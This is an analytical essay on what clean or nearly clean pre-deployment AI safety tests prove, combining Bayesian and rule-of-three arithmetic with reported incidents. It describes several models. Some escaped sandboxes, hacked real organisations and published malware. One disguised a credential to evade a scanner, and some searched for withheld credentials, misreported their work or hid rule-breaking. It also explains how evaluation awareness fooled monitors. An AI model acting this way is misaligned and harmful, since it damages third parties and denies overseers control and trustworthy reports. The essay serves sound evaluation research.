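# Judging the worth of pre-deployment safety tests that find almost nothing

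## What is a clean safety test, and how can it be read?

A pre-deployment safety test is a trial of an AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding assistant) before the developer releases it to the public or uses it inside the company. Testers look for particular failures, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon or deleting a customer's files without permission. The result is clean if the testers find none of the failures they looked for, and nearly clean if they find only minor ones. Developers publish such results in system cards, the documents on testing and safeguards that accompany a new model. It is hard to judge how much reassurance these results should give, because a test can find nothing for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

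### What testers look for, and what follows

Tests of dangerous abilities measure the most a model can do in fields such as biology and computer hacking. Misuse tests measure whether it will use those abilities to help someone with bad intentions, and how well the safeguards around it work. An alignment assessment checks whether the model acts against its developers' or users' intentions when nobody has asked it to. Companies divide these categories slightly differently. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on malicious use, loss of control, and abilities that can be used for both good and harm.

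A clean result can concern a model's ability to do harm or its willingness to do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates tests of maximum ability, which testers typically run before safeguards are added, from tests of the safeguards themselves in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports both kinds of result for online influence campaigns. A "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, fell well short of being able to run such a campaign alone, and the finished model refused the tasks. Clean ability results are more reassuring, because a model that can't do something harmful doesn't have to be trusted not to do it, but they are becoming rarer for the strongest models. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship of November 2026, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High"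 for biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Judging the safety of a model like that depends mostly on tests of its behaviour and safeguards.

Developers do much of the testing themselves, and outside groups add to it. One of these is the British government's AI Security Institute, which describes its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It considers the science too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe, but thinks they can help check companies' claims and push companies to improve. The timing of outside tests varies. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), one AI company said that outside tests on scheming and hacking came before broad internal use of its models, while another said that outside testers finished only afterwards.

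Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model as planned, add safeguards, limit who gets it, or hold it back. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI showed the US government what its models could do and then, at the government's request, first gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. Developers also test models before internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment tests, which are required before staff can use a new model broadly, and Anthropic carried out an alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it internally.

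A test can also lead a developer to change the model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a test in which an AI agent must get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio ran it on an early version of the model with the outer filters switched off. That version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a revised version that refused every request. The early version had also refused every request when the full production safeguards were on. If SecureBio had tested only the product that customers would get, its result would have been clean and it would have missed the weakness.

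### The kinds of test

A fixed prompt set, or benchmark, gives every model the same questions or tasks and scores the answers by the same rules, so that testers can compare models over time. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for flaws, usually changing tactics as the model responds. An automated audit uses one AI model to engage the tested model in simulated situations and another to score the tested model's behavior. In a human trial, one group of people has access to the model, while another has only ordinary tools such as web search. Testers then compare how well the two groups do a task that stands in for a harmful one.

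These tests differ in what they can find. A fixed set is easy to repeat, but its makers chose the questions in advance. Red teaming covers fewer areas in more depth, and the AI Security Institute notes that its experts usually run each scenario only once. Automated audits are meant to combine some of both advantages. According to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview and other models consists of 2,300 sessions per model, built from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigating model can invent the replies of users and software tools, and can rewind a conversation to try another line. Human trials come closest to measuring whether a model makes a person more dangerous, but they are too slow to run for every risk.

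The choice of test can decide whether a result looks clean. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. On OpenAI's own automated tests, the model resisted 99.79 percent of the time. Gray Swan, an outside firm, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests and estimated that 8.5 percent would succeed within 15 attempts. Some of that gap arises because 15 attempts give an attacker more chances than one. But an attacker making 15 independent attempts, each with a 0.21 percent chance of success, would succeed at most about 3 percent of the time. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the attacks and the test conditions.

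### Safe model, weak test or wasted effort

A clean result can be read in many ways, as a zero from the same system card shows. During an earlier cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test around very hard hacking puzzles and planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, attacked the shortcut 55.4 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

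The model may be safe, in the sense that it has learned to stay within the limits of its task. The fall from 55.4 percent to zero is decent support for this, and the older model's failures show that the test can detect the behaviour in at least some models.

The test may have been too weak to find the problem. OpenAI warns that the zero covers two planted services in one unusual kind of puzzle and does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. The AI Security Institute's tests support this warning. The institute put the same model into simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the model sometimes tried to attack outside targets, for example by slipping malicious code into other people's open-source software. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when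 they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to the model suspecting a simulation, so the 60 runs are not a forecast of real attacks. They do show that a clean result on one test does not guarantee that the same model will get a clean result on another.

Or perhaps the effort was wasted, because the developer would have done exactly the same thing without the test.

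When a test finds almost nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be weak, and evidence can favour one explanation over the other. The test can be a waste in either case, because that depends on whether its result could change a decision. If a company will launch on Tuesday whatever the testers report, an excellent test leaves everybody better informed but doesn't affect the launch. A crude test that takes an afternoon may be worth running if it occasionally stops a bad release, even though the company learns almost nothing from a pass. Decision theorists call the expected gain from choosing after a result instead of before it the value of information, and even a very accurate test can have none.

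### A thousand models

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a certain problem and 900 do not. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true share. A test flags some of the models and passes the rest. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it flags a model with the problem, and its *false alarm rate* is the chance that it flags a model without the problem. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent, the test wrongly flags 45 of the 900 models without the problem and passes the other 855.

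If the test has a sensitivity of 60 percent, it catches 60 of the 100 faulty models and misses 40. Of the 895 models that pass, 4.5 percent are faulty, compared with 10 percent before the test, so a clean result cuts the risk by more than half. If the sensitivity is 10 percent, the test catches 10 faulty models and misses 90. Of the 945 models that pass, 9.5 percent are faulty. A developer would see "pass" in both cases but would learn almost nothing from it in the second.

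| Sensitivity | Faulty models that pass | All models that pass | Faulty share of passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 90 | 945 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 98 | 953 | 10.3% | 1.03 |

The last column holds the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the result is if the model has the problem, divided by how probable it is if the model does not. For a pass, that is the share of faulty models that get through divided by the share of sound ones that do. At 60 percent sensitivity it is 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes one line:

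odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds that a model was faulty began at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 0.42 gives 0.42 to 9, or 40 to 855, which is the same 4.5 percent chance as before. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. This happens in the table when sensitivity drops to 5 percent and equals the false alarm rate, because the test then flags faulty and sound models equally often.

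At 2 percent, a pass becomes slight evidence that the model is faulty. This could happen if faulty models detected tests and behaved flawlessly in them, while sound models kept making ordinary mistakes.

The starting odds matter as much as the test. If 500 of the 1,000 models had the problem, the test with 60 percent sensitivity would pass 675 models, and 200 of those, or 30 percent, would be faulty. Finding a problem also tends to change the estimate more than finding nothing does. In the original example, the same test flags 105 models, 60 of them correctly, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 57 percent, while a pass lowers it only to 4.5 percent.

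In the same example, the test with 10 percent sensitivity flags ten faulty models and raises 45 false alarms. Even such a weak test may be worth running if examining those 55 models closely takes little effort compared with the harm ten bad releases would do, but the 945 passes offer little reassurance. The AI Security Institute has piloted a similar scheme, in which quick automated tests come first and worrying or surprising results trigger weeks of expert work. The institute considers how often the quick tests miss something an open question. If they missed faults as often as the test in the example, 90 of the 100 faulty models would never reach the experts.

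### Absence of evidence

Finding nothing can be evidence that nothing is there, so the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often bring up against clean safety tests, is wrong if taken literally. *Absence of Evidence*, an essay on the data scientist Allen Downey's website, defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The essay uses unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, there would be perhaps a 99 percent chance that someone had found one. Finding none is then a hundred times more likely if there are no unicorns, which makes it strong evidence of their absence. In a forensic-science paper on the saying, Taroni (2019) recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence in the night was a clue because the dog would have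 barked at a stranger.

A clean result is good evidence of safety only when the test would probably have found the problem. A test that would probably have missed it still provides a little evidence, as long as it flags systems with the problem more often than systems without it. In practice, a clean result often means little, because the search was poor or nobody knows how good it was.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a dangerous task shows a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers did not know how to draw out its full ability. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart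 conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right that a failure does not prove a model lacks an ability, but how much evidence it provides depends on the sensitivity of the particular test. They accept that, for misuse, a failure would be some evidence if testers were reliably better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they doubt that current testers are that good.

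Testers sometimes make this judgement about their own results. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in one simulated research task the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how long the model had to think, it remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio near 1 in the table.

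## What have nearly clean tests missed?

Apollo had to judge the worth of its test without knowing how the model would later behave. Later events sometimes show how much a test was worth. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described tests that had found little, the problems that followed, and why the tests had missed them.

### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic's staff used to start working with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot, a saved version of the unfinished model, was ready. Claude Mythos Preview gained so much ability in training that the company added a 24-hour testing window, described in the model's *System Card* (2026). During that time, only a small group could use the first deployable version, and nobody could run it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs commands by itself. Anthropic wanted to reduce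 the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments side by side. The card names these:

- a scaled-up automated behavioural audit;
- the same kind of audit on a variant whose internal activity the researchers had altered to suppress evaluation awareness;
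- tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities;
- measurements of how much the model can work out in a single internal pass, before it writes anything down;
- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents, with monitoring of what the model did;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
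- improvised red teaming by security experts, to see whether it would steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning aims of its own that it pursues across situations, and summarized its results in a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and the model went into internal use on 24 February.

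The result was nearly clean. The snapshot refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about malicious background instructions instead of following them. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. It was also better at reasoning without writing it down, which made it more plausible that a model could plan misconduct without showing it in its written reasoning. The snapshot also misrepresented its own work, by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong.

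Worse behaviour appeared once staff were using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's intent. Several searched for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes got them, occasionally after a direct warning not to work around the obstacle. In a later behavioural test, a simulated user asked an early version to try to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked.

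In fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing, early versions broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and then tried to hide it. One came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate.

Anthropic's retrospective gives three causes for the miss. First, the automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a great many sessions to see them. Second, only a small group had access, so the model was not exposed to the variety of work it would later be given. Third, the 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to focus on blatant failures.

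If the concealment cases occurred in one interaction in 100,000, and a test session counts as one interaction, Anthropic's standard audit of 2,300 sessions would have about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one, unless its scenarios provoked the behaviour much more often than ordinary work did. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had run its automated audit regularly during training and still did not clearly understand how serious the problem was, because the audit could not imitate long sessions on computers connected to a network. Staff had noticed some loosely similar reward hacking in training (scoring well by means the designers did not intend), but they could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

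The window's finding may well have been correct. After a substantial investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the incidents were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means and did not come from any hidden goal. If so, "no evidence of coherent misaligned goals" was true, and the mistake was treating it as enough reason to go ahead when so little was known about other risks, such as a model taking down a colleague's work without any such goal.

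Comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, also gave false comfort. All versions of Mythos Preview looked less risky on every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies, but the added danger came from its greater ability and the new jobs people gave it. Anthropic compares this to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder peaks. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, dislike the comparison because clients choose to climb, while the rest of us are more like passengers on a plane. They conclude that testing before deployment remains necessary, but that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

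Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. It still considered the testing window worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the real coding tools.

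Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process", so the check seems to have become a regular step. But Anthropic still relied on monitoring of internal use to catch rare cases of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, working around safeguards.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests also missed failures in a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company saw these failures after giving a limited number of staff monitored access to the model, and then paused that access.

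In one failure, a model was working on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules asked for public submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, but this one found a weakness in it after about an hour and published its result. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries credit it.

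In another case, the model found that other systems had successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. An automated scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It explained both to the user and in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI had developed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods and usually stopped when blocked. A short test without an escape is fairly informative about a model like that, but much less so about one that keeps trying. In the contest case, a test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no escape. Many safeguards also examine one action at a time, so they can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering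 instructions in long sessions, which a short test is unlikely to reveal.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can stop it until the user has reviewed what happened, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, searched other machines for it, and tried unsuccessfully to search some that belonged to other employees.

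OpenAI restored limited access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is another nearly clean result, and it is hard to weigh because OpenAI published no figures for the number of replays, the share of misconduct caught, or the number of sessions since access resumed. OpenAI notes that the model will not necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so some replays without misbehaviour may have been luck. The replays also contain only failures that somebody had already noticed. More encouragingly, OpenAI says that when the model improved on the tests built from incidents, it also behaved more safely in real use. If that holds up, these tests predict something that the older ones did not, but OpenAI gives no numbers for this either.

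### Anthropic's four incidents

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the news prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a Claude model might have had internet access. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

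To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for that search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

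Finding the four known cases again is some evidence that the wider search works, although four is a small number. The result also doesn't mean that there were no other cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more, which the company considered significantly less severe. In these, models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, or had reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

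All four serious incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must hack into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. The models were running without the hacking safeguards that protect released products, as is normal in tests of maximum ability. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

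Claude Mythos 5 published malware in the public repository from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies checking new software. One of these systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

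An unreleased research model broke into one outside system and stopped when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault kept the exercise running, and it eventually broke into a stranger's machine.

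Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 at its release reflected little of this. Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In September it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

#### Why the audit gave no warning

The immediate reason the alignment audit missed this behaviour is that Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. But the incidents took place in hacking tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so its testing had already produced the behaviour. Nobody noticed it until the review in July, and the January incident went unnoticed in the logs for about seven months. Testers who score a run only on whether the model solved the puzzle can easily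 overlook how it got there.

The behaviour also depended on what had happened earlier in a run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from the systems it was using, one at a time. The copies labelled 79 percent of these outputs as likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as likely real for only about 1 percent of its actions, and had mostly described it as part of a simulation.

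Researchers then inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the task at points near the harmful actions. The model stopped at once 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Auditors who used short conversations would mostly have observed the more obedient behavior.

These experiments also changed how Anthropic interpreted the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it wrote. It described the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and their conduct as reckless.

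Tests before release had given a faint warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

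Anthropic is now reasonably confident that dropping the practice tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model averaged about 4.1, while a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8. The original test results had also favored keeping the tasks, but they were too imprecise to outweigh a clear preference among users.

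#### What the new tests show

Anthropic then built simulations based on the incidents and added them to its standard pre-release tests. One is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Another is a set of ordinary software and data tasks that a model cannot finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, or tried to leave the sandbox in the other tasks.

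| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The pre-release audit had placed Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8, but in the new hacking exercise Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often. This is good evidence that the audit did not measure this weakness. The models' ranking also changes from column to column, so a good score in one column does not show that a model behaves well in general.

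The absolute numbers are less reliable. The hacking figures for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from 150 runs in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may therefore have done some of the harm because the simulation was unconvincing. Anthropic also does not know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

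The original search, by contrast, found break-ins in six of 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. Most of the 141,000 runs probably never put Mythos 5 in the same situation, so that figure does not measure how it behaves when the situation arises. Neither the 82 percent figure nor the one in 23,500 can be used to predict how often customers will see break-ins.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the hacking filters on its released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is a fair defence of the product, but a limited one. The tasks in the sandbox column were ordinary technical work, and Mythos 5 still tried to escape the sandbox in 59 percent of runs.

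A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack carried it out in 38 percent of runs, which shows that the test can detect the behaviour.

Monitoring can miss harmful behaviour too. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. So the mistaken reasoning that accompanied the attack would probably have kept this monitor from raising an alarm. Newer monitors, which can block a model while it is working, caught the behaviour reliably.

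Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there too, so a configuration error cannot explain everything it did that summer. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, and Anthropic later called its behaviour severe.

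The detailed account of the four incidents still comes from Anthropic itself. The company signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, with an option to extend, and promised access to staff and confidential information. No report from it had appeared by early December 2026. METR did publish two other pieces about Anthropic that autumn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report.

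### Counting the misses

We can't infer from three such cases in one year that pre-deployment tests usually fail. When a test misses something serious, there is an incident to investigate and write about, but nobody publishes an account of a model that passed its tests and then behaved well for a year. The three misses could therefore be out of ten clean results or out of several hundred.

Unlike the table of a thousand models in the previous section, the published cases leave out the faulty models that tests caught, because developers often repair a fault before release and outsiders may never hear of it. They also leave out the sound models that passed. The cases establish that some faulty models get through, but no one knows whether a typical test misses 5 in 100 faulty models or 90 in 100.

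Other misses remain unknown, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and found the fourth only because it was preparing files for METR. A company that never searches its logs will have no such incidents to report. These cases therefore don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI test worse than their competitors. The news site The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

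Companies also choose what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring because it voluntarily disclosed so many problems, but only on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst ones. Outsiders can do little to check that assumption.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Anthropic is setting up regular publication, with criteria for what it will report and when. Both efforts would make the list of known failures more complete, but neither would provide a miss rate unless someone also recorded the cases where nothing went wrong. To do this, a developer could decide on the day a model passes how long to follow it in use and what would count as a failure, then publish the outcome even if nothing happens.

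## How low a failure rate does a run of zero failures establish?

Without records of that kind, an outsider can still work out what a clean result rules out, as long as the developer reports the number of trials. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of uses, and the trials are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The probability of no failure is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)^n in *n* trials. A model that fails once in 100 uses gets through 10 trials without failing about 90 percent of the time, but gets through 520 only 0.5 percent of the time. If a model gets through 520, a failure rate of 1 percent is therefore hard to believe. A rate of one in 1,000 is still quite believable, because such a model gets through 520 trials more often than not.

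### The rule of three

To find an upper bound, we ask how high the failure rate could be before the clean run became too much of a coincidence. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in the medical journal JAMA in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6 percent.

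For 520 clean trials, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 uses. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce about 5,700 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, or 100 a day if the rate is one in 10,000. The table shows how easily models with low failure rates pass.

| True failure rate | Failures per day at a million uses | Chance of passing 520 trials | Chance of passing 10,000 trials | Clean trials needed to bound the rate at this level |
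|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | about 3 million |

Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and concealed it in under one in 100,000 interactions. To rule out a failure that rare by ordinary sampling, Anthropic would have needed at least 300,000 sessions without a failure, which is 130 times the size of its standard audit.

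95 percent confidence means that if the failure rate were at the bound or higher, a clean run would happen at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what we believed before the test.

The bound is also more pessimistic than a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism builds up when people combine such figures. Suppose a developer tests for ten kinds of failure with 520 separate prompts each, finds nothing, and adds the ten bounds to get a total failure rate of up to 5.7 percent. If all ten rates were at their limits, the chance of ten clean runs would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. The correct 95 percent bound on the sum of the ten rates is about 0.57 percent, the same as the bound on each rate alone.

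### What 520 clean prompts are worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this arithmetic to work out which claims a safety benchmark can support. Many of its examples use 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4 percent chance of showing no failures on 520 prompts, so the test's sensitivity to such a model is only about 41 percent.

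The likelihood ratio also depends on how often an acceptable model would pass, and so on what "acceptable" means. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails half as often. The worse model has a 59.4 percent chance of producing no failures and the better one has a 77.1 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. If "acceptable" instead means that the model never fails, it always passes, and the ratio is 0.59.

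In the example of a thousand models, the chance of a fault starts at 10 percent. A test with no failures lowers it to 7.9 percent if the alternative is a model with half the failure rate, and to 6.2 percent if the alternative is a model that never fails, even though the prompts and results are the same. A developer that wants to know whether retraining has completely removed a fault should use the comparison with zero, while one that hopes a new filter has halved the failures should use the comparison with half. Readers cannot interpret a published likelihood ratio unless they know which two hypotheses it compares.

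The general formula, when failures are rare, is

likelihood ratio of a clean sheet ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

where r is the better model's failure rate as a fraction of the worse model's. The ratio approaches 1, and the evidence disappears, as p becomes small. At a failure rate of 1 percent, with the same 520 prompts and a rival at half the rate, a clean sheet cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of almost 14. At one in 10,000 it cuts them by less than 3 percent.

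Kaur also calculates when a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one. With 520 prompts and a rival that fails half as often, this happens when the worse model's failure rate is above about one in 750, because failures are then common enough that seeing none is surprising. At a lower rate of one in 1,000, a single failure multiplies the odds that the tested model is the worse one by 1.54, while a run with no failures divides them by only 1.3.

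Kaur's result is a useful reply to people who think clean benchmarks are worthless, but it is easy to read too much into it. Kaur finds that when the worse model fails on 1 percent of prompts, a run with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. But both results favour the better model, because the worse model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times. A single failure favours the worse model, yet carries less evidence than a clean run, only when the worse model's failure rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375. If one of the two models never fails, a single genuine failure rules that model out, whatever the other's failure rate.

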